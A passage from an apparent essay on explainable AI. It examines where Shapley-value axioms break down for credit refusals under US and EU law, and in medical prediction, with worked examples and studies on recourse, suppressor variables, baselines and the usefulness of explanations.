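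Some applicants can't do anything to get approved. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, construct a dataset of 160 past borrowers in which the most accurate model approves only people under 60 with savings of at least 60,000. The model would approve a quarter of the people in the data, so the average prediction is 0.25. A 65-year-old with less than 60,000 in savings gets a prediction of 0, so their attributions must add up to −0.25. Either being over 60 or having low savings is enough for a refusal, so the two features are interchangeable and the Shapley value gives each −0.125. Both value functions give this result. The applicant learns that savings mattered as much as age, but could save for years without any chance of approval.

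Cheon and colleagues call such explanations "reasons without recourse" and measured how common they are. They trained models on three public loan datasets and explained every refusal with a list of up to four features, as a US lender might. They chose the features using SHAP, LIME, and versions of both that leave out features nobody can change, such as age. They then checked whether changing any one of the listed features, within possible limits, would have led to approval.

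The table gives their results for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up the weighted features. All figures are percentages of refused applicants.

| Dataset | No change would help | Changing one feature would be enough | LIME lists no such feature | SHAP lists no such feature | SHAP without unchangeable features lists none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit (5,842 people) | 22.2 | 41.0 | 92.7 | 77.3 | 70.3 |
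| German credit (1,000 people) | 7.4 | 74.2 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 65.1 |
| Give Me Credit (120,268 people) | 15.6 | 72.4 | 65.5 | 46.8 | 33.1 |

The remaining applicants would have had to change two or more features at once. Results were similar for a more complex model built from many decision trees, where SHAP listed no useful feature for 82.3%, 99.1% and 43.3% of refused applicants.

These figures partly reflect the models rather than the explanations. In the home-equity data, 59% of refused applicants could not have gained approval by changing any single feature, so no list could have included a useful one. For the other 41%, SHAP listed at least one useful feature in just over half of cases. It did so for almost three-quarters of such applicants in the third dataset and for none in the German data. Only 9 of the 36 German features can change, which explains why leaving out the others helped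 so much there. It helped much less in the home-equity data, so unchangeable features are only part of the problem.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score, the probability that a random possible change to one feature would lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x + a) = \text{approved} \mid a \in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

Here $A_j(x)$ is the set of changes a person with features $x$ could make to feature $j$, including any knock-on effects on other features. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would get approval with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Age can't change, so it scores 0.

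Responsiveness scores break completeness, because the three scores add up to 5/3 although the prediction can only rise from 0 to 1. They can also break the null-player axiom, because a feature that the model ignores gets a positive score if changing it also changes a feature that the model uses. Neither violation is a defect for someone who wants a loan. Lists based on these scores contained only responsive features by construction, and the study did not test whether real applicants could act on them.

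Even knowing which feature to change may not be enough to gain approval. Cheon and colleagues tested this by keeping the exact amounts in the third dataset instead of sorting them into bands. One applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have been approved after cutting this to 66% but not to 55%. Another had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only change to income that could have led to approval was a drop of at least 581. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists included at least one feature for which every change past some threshold, in the direction people expect, would lead to approval.

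Completeness is a sensible requirement for the developer, and if the lender passes the resulting shares on as advice, the mistake is the lender's. For an applicant who wants recourse, the axiom itself is wrong, because it forces a method to distribute the gap even when nothing the applicant does can close it. The success axiom, which requires an explanation for every case, also fails when the explanation is meant to offer recourse, even in Amgoud and Ben-Naim's own example of a refused loan. No such explanation exists for the 22.2% of home-equity applicants whom no change would help. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the usual explanation from such applicants and alerting the developer or regulator.

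However, applicants can use reasons for more than deciding what to change. Cheon and colleagues note that US notices are also meant to reveal discrimination and help people correct errors in their records. A 65-year-old applicant can't change their age, but could complain that it counted against them. A list of responsive features would leave age out, so the applicant wouldn't learn from it that they had grounds to complain.

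### Two applicants with the same debts

Maria is 34 and has $2,000 in savings, while Paul is 58 and has $30,000. Both spend 52% of their income on debt payments, and a lender refuses both because its model uses only this ratio and gives anyone above 45% a score 60 points below average. Honegger's separability axiom requires their explanations to differ because Maria and Paul differ.

Two of the other axioms imply the opposite, that Maria and Paul must get identical attributions. The null-player axiom, applied to the model, gives age and savings zero for both applicants, and completeness then gives the debt ratio the full −60 in each case. No method can therefore satisfy all three axioms for this lender. A method based on the conditional value function might give the two applicants different attributions, because age and savings can be correlated with debt, but only by assigning nonzero attributions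 to facts the lender never considered.

The identical explanations seem right for the applicants, the developer and an auditor. Maria and Paul each learn what decided their application. The developer can see that the model applied the same rule twice. An auditor concerned about age discrimination learns that a younger and an older applicant failed for the same reason, which different explanations would obscure. So the fault is in the axiom, and reading the explanations more carefully would not fix it.

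The best argument for separability is that it rules out methods too blunt to be useful, such as one that tells every refused applicant "your finances are insufficient." But a method can easily satisfy the axiom without improving its explanations, for example by printing each applicant's age at the top of the letter.

If we amend the axiom to count only differences that matter to the model and to the person asking, it can apply differently to reasons and to advice. Suppose the lender makes an exception for applicants with at least $32,000 in savings. Maria and Paul are still rejected for the same reason: they have too much debt and not enough savings to make up for it. But Paul needs to save only $2,000 more and Maria needs $30,000, so they should get different advice. Separability is therefore reasonable for the advice but not for the reason, though the same letter may contain both.

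### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, entitle refused applicants to specific reasons. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, says that lenders must disclose the principal reasons and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons "must relate only to those factors actually scored in the system". The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But the lender cannot simply cite internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score, according to the regulation's text as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

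The commentary allows several ways to choose the reasons and describes two. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires a total of 455.

| | Income | Credit history | Time at address | Total |
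|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 180 | 150 | 90 | 420 |
| Average of all applicants | 200 | 160 | 80 | 440 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 190 | 200 | 70 | 460 |

This person lost the most points on income (20) when compared with all applicants, but on credit history (50) when compared with those who just passed. When there are a dozen factors and only four can be listed, the two methods could produce different lists.

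For a scorecard like this one, which only adds points, the differences from either average are the Shapley values for that baseline. Both methods therefore satisfy completeness, so it can't be used to choose between them. The commentary's methods don't directly apply to a model with interactions, such as Dana's bonus for having both a good income and a clean record, because no factor has a score of its own. The commentary also allows any method with "substantially similar" results, but this doesn't determine how a lender should divide an interaction between the factors.

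Retraining can also change the reasons. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model in which income and the debt ratio are so closely correlated that each could be the top factor in about half of 20 retrainings, and they warn that the applicant's notice would change as a result. The changed notice can still be accurate. If the new model relies more on the debt ratio, then the debt ratio is the actual reason for its decision, which the commentary requires the lender to disclose.

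In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet, which carried out the assessment, told her only that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good. She was in much the same position as Dana, whom the lender refused even though her attributions add up to a positive number.

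The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in this position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to an attribution, although the court offered it as an example, not a requirement. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

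The right still stood in late 2026, but companies could refuse abusive requests. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access* reports a March 2026 ruling that a company may refuse a request for personal data made solely to seek compensation for an alleged GDPR breach.

Neither the US rules nor the EU judgment adopts any of the axioms as such, but some of their requirements come close.

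| Axiom | Regulation B | EU judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Close: refused applicants are entitled to reasons | Close: applies to significant, fully automated decisions |
| Null player | Close: lenders may cite only factors they scored | Close: the person must be able to tell which data the company used |
| Completeness | Not required: reasons need no numbers | Not required |
| Symmetry and additivity | Not required | Not required |
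| Separability | Not required | Not required |

In Maria and Paul's case, Regulation B works against separability. If a lender automatically refuses anyone above a debt limit, the commentary requires it to disclose that factor, which is the same for both applicants. Citing their different ages or savings would misstate the reason. Because US lenders must give reasons, they also cannot stay silent when an applicant has no recourse. They would have to give the reasons and add that changing them would not help.

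The legal counterpart of the null-player axiom would keep race out of Dana's letter, but the letter would have to name her postcode if that was a principal reason. That could alert her or an auditor to a possible proxy for race. Regulation B also used to have an "effects test", under which a practice that disproportionately harmed one group without adequate justification could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. In April 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that removed this test but kept the duty to give reasons. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the change took effect on July 21, and fair-housing groups and others are challenging it in court. The last briefs are due in January 2027, and the revised rule applies in the meantime.

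Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The auditor would therefore need evidence that the lender chose postcodes because of race, and neither the 0 nor the −8 for race is evidence of that. But Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep checking for proxy discrimination, and notes that they can still be liable for unintended effects under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. If Dana had applied for a mortgage, the auditor could still start from the 32-point gap between the groups and ask the lender to justify the postcode rule.

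## Where do plausible axioms fail in medical prediction?

A refused loan applicant wants a different decision from the lender's model, so a change that raises the score is enough. A patient with a high predicted risk of stroke wants to avoid the stroke, and a lower prediction does not help if the patient's health stays the same. A doctor can therefore ask both what drove the model's output and what drives the disease. Shapley's axioms only govern how a method divides up the model's output, but a doctor may well find them plausible while thinking about the disease.

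### Features that go together

Medical measurements are often correlated, so anyone choosing an explanation method has to decide whether a feature can get credit for its correlation with other features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the use. They describe the interventional value function, which gives no credit to a feature the model doesn't use, as "true to the model", and the conditional one, which they call observational, as "true to the data".

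They illustrate the difference with 25,535 people from a US health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). As with Dana's phone, the interventional function gave BMI zero, while the conditional function gave it a share of the attribution, which left less for the other features. Zero is the right answer for a developer. But a doctor could not infer from it that BMI is unrelated to mortality, since the zero results from leaving BMI out of the model.

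The conditional function can't be used to answer the disease question reliably either, because it still explains the model's predictions. In this model, a larger waist and higher blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death, perhaps because serious illness can cause weight loss and low blood pressure. *Predicting 1-year mortality of patients with diabetes mellitus in Kazakhstan* (2023) similarly reports that patients without hypertension had higher predicted mortality. Few readers would conclude that raising a diabetic patient's blood pressure would protect them, but they could more easily make the same mistake with a less familiar measurement.

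Chen and colleagues then compared the two functions on two tasks. For one, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They used each function to rank every applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time in ranked order, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. They fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the conditional one gave credit to correlated features that barely affected the model's predictions.

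This result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature equals the drop in output when we set that feature to its average. The test also let applicants change features that nobody can change in practice. Still, the result shows that applying the null-player axiom to the model suits someone who wants to change the model's output.

The other task was to find genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated the drug response so they would know which genes affected it. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined the response as the sum of those genes' activity plus random noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that gives most features a weight of zero, and ranked the genes by the average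 size of their Shapley values. This time the conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes.

Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If two genes are nearly always active together and only the second affects the response, Lasso may keep the first and drop the second. The null-player axiom, applied to the model, then requires the second gene to get zero credit. The conditional function gives it some credit, enough for a biologist to include it among the genes to test. Chen and colleagues conclude that the axiom is "not necessarily a useful axiom in general".

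But a biologist can keep the axiom and change the model. When Chen and colleagues trained an Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, the interventional values also found more of the 40 genes than they had with Lasso. The two solutions worked about equally well, but preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. A hospital that has to explain a model it already uses doesn't have this option.

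Both solutions also give credit to genes that are merely correlated with a cause. This matters more to a doctor who might treat a patient based on the ranking than to a biologist who will test the candidates in a laboratory. The simulated response was a simple sum, so the experiment doesn't show how well either method finds genes that act in combination.

### A feature that only corrects another

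A model can predict a disease better by giving a large weight to a feature that has no association with that disease. Such a feature, called a suppressor variable, removes irrelevant variation from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual.

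For example, suppose that half of a clinic's patients are 40 and half are 70, and that half of each group has the disease. A healthy 40-year-old has a reading of 120, a healthy 70-year-old has 140, and the disease adds 20. The model's score is the reading, minus 20 if the patient is 70.

| Patient | Reading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40, healthy | 120 | 120 |
| 40, with the disease | 140 | 140 |
| 70, healthy | 140 | 120 |
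| 70, with the disease | 160 | 140 |

The score identifies every patient with the disease. Without age, the model would fail, because a reading of 140 could belong to a sick 40-year-old or a healthy 70-year-old. The sick 40-year-old's reading is 10 points above the average of 130.

| Value function | Reading alone | Age alone | Both | Attribution to reading | Attribution to age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
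| Interventional | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0 | 10 | +5 | +5 |

The interventional function gives all 10 points to age and none to the reading, because 140 is the average reading. Under the conditional function, neither feature is informative alone, so by symmetry each gets 5 points. Both rows satisfy Shapley's axioms and reasonably answer the model question. But a doctor could easily conclude from them that being 40 puts a patient at higher risk, although the disease is equally common at both ages.

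*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived the attributions for a more general case, in which two features share random noise. Both kinds of Shapley value gave credit to the suppressor whenever the noise was correlated, and so did gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations. A suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the feature that carries the information. A simpler model doesn't prevent the misreading. Anyone can follow the clinic's score, but to understand why the model subtracts 20, they need to know how age, blood pressure and the disease are related.

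The disease question matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Suppose the 40-year-old takes a drug that lowers the reading to 120. The score also falls to 120, but the disease remains, because the disease caused the high reading. A counterfactual explanation that recommended a lower reading would be correct about the model but useless as medical advice. Haufe and colleagues call such recommendations "irresponsible to apply to the target itself", where the target is whatever the model predicts.

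They propose that a method should credit only features that are statistically associated with the target. Several methods do this in Wilming and colleagues' example. One measures how each feature varies with the model's output across patients. It would give age zero credit in the clinic, since patients of both ages have the same average score. Another is a Shapley value whose value function measures how well features predict the target, so Shapley's axioms alone don't require a method to credit a suppressor.

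The proposed condition is another plausible axiom, and it fails for other purposes. A developer who saw that age had been assigned zero importance might delete it and ruin the model. The condition can also hide real causes. Suppose a disease affects people who carry exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. For each variant, half the carriers and half the non-carriers get the disease, so neither variant is associated with it alone, although the two together determine who gets it. A method that met the condition would assign no importance to either variant, a serious failure for a scientist looking for genes that interact. Wilming and colleagues limit their analysis to a linear example and leave interactions to later work. Haufe and colleagues describe their condition as necessary rather than sufficient, and hold that no single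 explanation can serve a developer, a doctor and a regulator.

Recent clinical papers still mix claims about how a model makes predictions with claims about what causes the outcome. *Explainable artificial intelligence model predicting the risk of all-cause mortality* (2025), a study of patients with type 2 diabetes, says that negative SHAP values "indicate protective effects", then says a few sentences later that SHAP analysis does not imply causation. The warning is correct, but "protective" is a causal word, and a reader who remembers only the chart will probably remember it as showing causes.

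### Trial criteria with "no effect"

Cancer drug trials exclude many patients, for instance because of a laboratory result. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) examined which of these exclusion criteria affect a trial's result. They used the health records of 61,094 people with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer to imitate completed trials under different criteria. For each version, they calculated the hazard ratio, which compares the death rate of patients who got the treatment with that of patients who didn't. A ratio below 1 means that treated patients died at a lower rate.

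Each criterion is a player in this game, and its Shapley value is the average change in the hazard ratio when researchers add it, over all combinations of the other criteria. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Liu's team wrote that criteria with Shapley values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival".

That doesn't follow, because a criterion can also get zero if its effects cancel out, as the guarantor's did in the lender's model. The hazard ratios below are invented for illustration.

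| Criteria in use | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.75 |
| B only | 0.70 |
| A and B | 0.75 |

Criterion A lowers the ratio by 0.05 if researchers add it first and raises it by 0.05 if they add it second. These effects cancel, so A's Shapley value is 0, even though dropping A from a trial that uses both criteria would lower the ratio from 0.75 to 0.70. This objection is simpler than the impossibility theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues apply to the study, and doesn't depend on it. They prove the theorem for features that vary continuously, whereas a criterion is either in use or not.

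The inference was weak, but the conclusion may still be right. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (2025) cites the work as finding little variation in hazard ratios across combinations of criteria. If the ratio hardly varied, there were no large effects to cancel, and this is much better evidence than an average near zero. Liu and colleagues also tested broader criteria directly. The number of eligible patients more than doubled on average, and the hazard ratio fell by an average of 0.05, so the treatments looked slightly more effective. (A later review, *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*, mistakenly reports this as an increase.)

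An eligibility criterion with no effect on the hazard ratio could still protect patients by keeping vulnerable people away from side effects, so the team needed separate evidence on safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021) reports that in the 22 earlier cancer trials the team examined, with more than 11,500 patients, about the same share of patients withdrew because of side effects whether the criteria were strict or loose. A January 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, still cites the project as a way to relax criteria without sacrificing safety. The direct tests and the safety data support that claim far better than the Shapley values do.

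A single hazard ratio can also fail to show differences between patients. The 2025 study used machine learning to group real patients by prognosis. According to ecancer's *New AI platform identifies which patients are likely to benefit most*, high-risk patients survived less time and benefited less from treatment than patients in the original trials. So a doctor advising a frail patient can't rely on the average for everyone who became eligible, even if the eligibility criteria didn't affect that average.

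### Compared with whom?

In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) explained the same neural network prediction, whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years, using two comparison groups. Compared with the whole survey population, which included many women and younger people, his age and sex were among the main reasons for his predicted risk. Compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more.

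Completeness holds in both cases, but the total is different. Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, who retells the case with a man of 75, states the general relationship. The attributions under two baselines differ in total by exactly the difference between the average predictions for the two groups:

$$\sum_i \phi_i^{\text{everyone}} - \sum_i \phi_i^{\text{older men}} = E_{\text{older men}}[f(X)] - E_{\text{everyone}}[f(X)]$$

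For example, suppose his predicted risk is 70%, the average for everyone is 25%, and the average for older men is 60%. His features have to account for 45 percentage points when he is compared with everyone, but only 10 when he is compared with older men. The 35-point difference is the extra risk he shares with other older men.

Pliatsika calls the general population a clinically irrelevant baseline for this man, and argues that an explanation is underspecified until someone states what it is for. His doctor would probably agree, since neither of them can change his age or sex. But someone planning health services for a whole city may want to know how much of the predicted mortality comes from age, and for that the general population is the right comparison. Completeness doesn't determine which baseline to use, just as it doesn't determine which of the two averages a lender should use.

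The age-matched baseline can also lead readers to mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the disease. Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest that physical activity may have gained importance because it lengthens active life, particularly in older people. That may be true, but illness also stops people from exercising. If inactivity mostly serves as a sign of illness in the model, the man could take up walking and benefit much less than we would expect from the attribution. Comparing him with people his own age doesn't show which explanation is right.

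Clinical researchers have started to match patients by age. *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* (2025) compares each patient with healthy people within about two years of the same age, which it describes as "not standard in current SHAP applications". In *Survival machine learning models for predicting all-cause and case-specific mortality risk* (2025), a study of fatty liver disease, age was the most important feature for patients overall, with an average SHAP value of 0.176. Among middle-aged patients, age ranked fifth, with an average of 0.017, and smoking ranked first. Part of this change is expected when everyone in the comparison is about the same age, but the study analysed the age groups separately, so the models may also have differed.

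Another problem with completeness is that the attributions may add up to something other than a risk. *Concurrent Diabetes Mellitus and Periodontitis in U.S. Adults* (2026) states that its SHAP values are contributions to the logarithm of a relative hazard, not causal effects or changes in a patient's five-year risk. On that scale, an attribution of about 0.7 doubles the hazard. This adds about 2 percentage points for a patient who would otherwise have a 2% risk of dying within five years, but 16 points for one with a 20% risk. Both patients would see the same attribution for the feature, and their attributions would still sum to the model's output, even though the change in risk is very different.

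### When one feature causes another

Symmetry seems less fair when one of two interchangeable features causes the other. Suppose a gene variant always raises the level of a certain protein, and nothing else does. Knowing either fact tells us the other, so under the conditional value function each alone is worth, say, 20 points of risk, and both together are also worth 20. Symmetry gives them 10 each. A geneticist might object that the variant should get all 20 because the protein level is a consequence of it.

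Frye and colleagues allow this in their asymmetric Shapley values, where the user chooses how much weight each order of the features gets. With two features, if $w$ is the weight on the order that starts with the variant, then

$$\phi_{\text{variant}} = w\,v(\text{variant}) + (1-w)\,\bigl[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{protein})\bigr]$$

and the protein gets the rest. The ordinary Shapley value has $w = 1/2$. Setting $w = 1$ puts the cause first, which gives the variant 20 and the protein 0. Setting $w = 0$ puts the effect first and reverses the result. Frye and colleagues call these the distal and proximate approaches.

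The order in which features are considered can greatly change their Shapley values in real data. In a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, race and native country before all the other features, sex had the largest value of any feature, because it also helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. Medical models that include test results can have the same problem. If a model uses a patient's lung function, smoking may get little credit even if it caused the damage.

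Putting effects first can instead show whether a feature matters after accounting for its measured effects. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which women applied more often to one department and men to the other. With department placed before gender, gender's value was about zero when it affected admission only through the choice of department, and non-zero when men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. A hospital could use the same order to check whether race affects a predicted risk after accounting for the patient's measured health.

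These examples suggest that the repair replaces symmetry with a decision about what the explanation is for. The geneticist wants the variant first, but a doctor with a drug that lowers the protein may want the protein first, since the drug can't change the variant. Both orders satisfy the remaining axioms, so those axioms can't determine which one to use.

A study of epilepsy shows that people can misread these values too. Frye and colleagues trained a network to detect seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each divided into 178 steps. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit over the whole second. When the researchers ordered the steps by time, the values fell to about a hundredth of their initial size after 25 steps. The later steps add little once the network has the first 25, which they confirmed by training separate models on longer and longer portions of the recordings.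 But each recording is an arbitrary second from a longer signal, so its start isn't systematically more informative than the rest, and a neurologist who looked for signs of a seizure only in the opening moments would be misreading the result. On this point, the evenly spread values that symmetry requires are less misleading.

The method also depends on getting the causes right. Frye and colleagues warn that users should include only causal relationships that an expert has verified, because incorrect ones would cancel the benefits. In medicine the direction is often uncertain, as with inactivity and illness in the 74-year-old man. Even with the correct causal order, the method doesn't measure what a treatment would do, because its value function still relies on correlations, which a third factor might explain. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes Shapley Flow, an alternative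 that gives credit to the arrows in a causal diagram instead of to the features. This avoids splitting the same credit between a cause and its effect, but it still requires someone to specify the diagram.

### Two patients at a treatment threshold

Honegger's stability axiom, that similar cases must get similar explanations, seems especially sensible in medicine, where a small difference in a measurement may be noise. In a hypothetical case, a hospital offers a preventive drug to anyone whose predicted ten-year risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. Ruth and Helen are both 60 and have identical records, except that Ruth's systolic blood pressure is 138 and Helen's is 140. The model puts Ruth's risk at 9.9% and Helen's at 10.1%, so the hospital offers the drug only to Helen.

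If the hospital explains the predicted risks, stability is the right requirement. Ruth's attributions add 3.9 percentage points to the average risk of 6% and Helen's add 4.1, so nearly identical explanations are accurate. They also answer the disease question well, to the extent that the model reflects the disease, because nothing happens in a person's arteries when a predicted risk passes 10%.

If the hospital explains the decisions, stability conflicts with completeness. If an offer counts as 1 and no offer as 0, and 20% of patients get an offer, Ruth's attributions must add up to −0.2 and Helen's to +0.8. These totals differ by 1 however close the two blood pressures are, so the explanations can't be nearly the same. As with the fraud detector's cut-off, a method that made them similar would hide how small a difference decided the outcome. Two readings of the same person's blood pressure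 often differ by more than two points, so Ruth would have good reason to ask for a second measurement.

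## What else could justify an axiom?

Most of the failures in credit and medicine happen because somebody applies an axiom to a use it doesn't suit. Several researchers have therefore proposed choosing explanations based less on how plausible an axiom sounds and more on what people do with the result. They suggest testing explanations on a task, treating axioms as descriptions of a method, stating the question before computing an answer, or using only axioms that help the people affected. Each proposal has advantages over relying on intuition alone, but all of them still require judgement.

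### Usefulness for a task

Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation is valuable only if it improves outcomes in a well-defined task. Like Bilodeau and colleagues, they want researchers to define the task first. They point out that a theorem supports Shapley values, but none guarantees that a faithful explanation helps people understand a model or use its predictions.

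Their framework, which they revised in 2026, comes from statistical decision theory. A researcher has to specify what the decision-maker doesn't know, which actions and information are available, and how good or bad each outcome would be (its utility). In one example, a doctor must decide whether to perform an invasive biopsy without knowing whether the patient has the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
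|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 0 | −100 |
| No biopsy | −10 | −10 |

If the probability of disease is $p$, a biopsy has an expected utility of $-100(1-p)$, and doing nothing has a utility of −10. With these numbers, the doctor should perform a biopsy only if $p$ is above 0.9. An explanation can improve the decision only by helping the doctor judge whether a patient's probability of disease is above 0.9.

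Hullman and colleagues define three values of an explanation. Two concern an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each combination of information and disease occurs and always takes the best action. Let $R$ be this reasoner's average utility and $B$ the average utility of real doctors. Let $X$ be the patient's features and $H$ the doctor's own judgement.

$$\Delta_{\text{theoretic}} = R_X - R_\varnothing, \qquad \Delta_{\text{complementary}} = R_{H \cup X} - R_H, \qquad \Delta_{\text{behavioural}} = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$$

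The theoretic value is how much an ideal reasoner gains from the features, compared with knowing only how common the disease is. The complementary value is how much the features add to the information already in the doctor's judgement. The behavioural value is the change in real doctors' results when they also get the explanation, which only an experiment can measure.

For example, suppose that half of a clinic's patients have the disease. Their records put 40% of patients at a risk of 95% and the rest at a risk of 20%. Without the records, the best policy is to biopsy no one, which averages −10. With them, an ideal reasoner would biopsy the high-risk group, averaging −5 in that group and −8 overall, so the theoretic value is 2. If doctors' own judgement already identifies half of the high-risk group, they could average −9 without the records, so the complementary value is 1. If doctors who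 see the records and the model's predictions average −9, and adding the explanation raises this to −8.6, the behavioural value is 0.4.

A researcher can calculate the first two values without showing anyone an explanation. If they are close to zero, an expensive user study is probably not worth running. In an example with real house sales, knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points, but by only 9 points if the reasoner already had a person's estimate of the price.

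### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Hullman and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction adds nothing for the ideal reasoner. Let $x$ be the features, $\hat y$ the prediction, $z$ the explanation and $s$ the unknown fact, such as whether the patient has the disease. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(s \mid x, \hat y, z) = \frac{p(z \mid x, \hat y, s)}{p(z \mid x, \hat y)}\; p(s \mid x, \hat y) = p(s \mid x, \hat y)$$

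The fraction equals 1 because $x$ and $\hat y$ determine $z$. The reasoner therefore has the same beliefs with or without the explanation, takes the same action, and does equally well.

Real people can still benefit, because they don't make perfect use of the information they have. Hullman and colleagues describe people who can't easily work out what a long record implies and may find a short list of important features easier to use. Others form sensible beliefs but choose badly. An explanation may help them decide when to trust the model, perhaps by letting them check whether it highlights the features they would have relied on themselves. This check only works if their own expectations are good, so someone who knows nothing about the disease can't use it.

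Satisfying Shapley's axioms therefore can't make an attribution more informative than the record for a doctor deciding about a biopsy. It could make the record easier to use, but whether it does depends on the doctors, and we can't determine that from algebra or the researcher's intuition.

The proof doesn't cover everyone who wants an explanation, though, because it assumes that the same features and prediction always come with the same explanation. An auditor may not know whether a lender's model uses postcodes, and a model that uses them and one that doesn't could both give Dana 540 points. The auditor can't work out from her file and score which model the lender has, but might learn this from an explanation computed by running the model on altered files.

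### Right answers with random highlights

Hullman and colleagues estimated the behavioural value of explanations from the results of earlier experiments. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive with the help of a model's prediction. A heat map highlighting the words the model weighted most raised the proportion of correct answers by 0.10. Showing people similar reviews raised it by 0.08, and highlighting random words by 0.07.

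A test of usefulness can mislead, because its scores alone could make random highlighting look like a good way to explain a model. The random highlights produced most of the improvement, even though they are unrelated to the model's reasons and ignore the null-player axiom, as they can highlight a word that the model gives no weight. They probably helped because people followed the prediction more often when it came with something that looked like evidence. That helps if the model is more accurate than they are, but would do harm if it were less accurate.

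We can partly fix this by comparing each explanation with a random one, which leaves a benefit of about 0.03 for highlighting the right words. This is a better kind of evidence for an axiom than its plausibility, because it isolates what people gain when an explanation reflects the model. But it covers one model and one task, and tests only whether the highlighted words mattered to the model, so it is not evidence for additivity or completeness.

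In another experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation, including one written by experts, changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Most readers can probably tell whether a review is positive without help, so the explanations had little room to improve accuracy. They might still be useful for a harder task.

Hullman and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which they describe as covering 370 studies. That number must refer to effect sizes, the separate results that a meta-analysis combines, because the paper describes its data as over 300 effect sizes from over 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*,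 puts this gap at 0.35, but also finds that people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.53. So even a measured benefit depends on a baseline that somebody has to choose, and the same collaboration can look like a success or a failure. These averages cover all kinds of help from AI, so they are only weak evidence about explanations in particular.

### Axioms as descriptions

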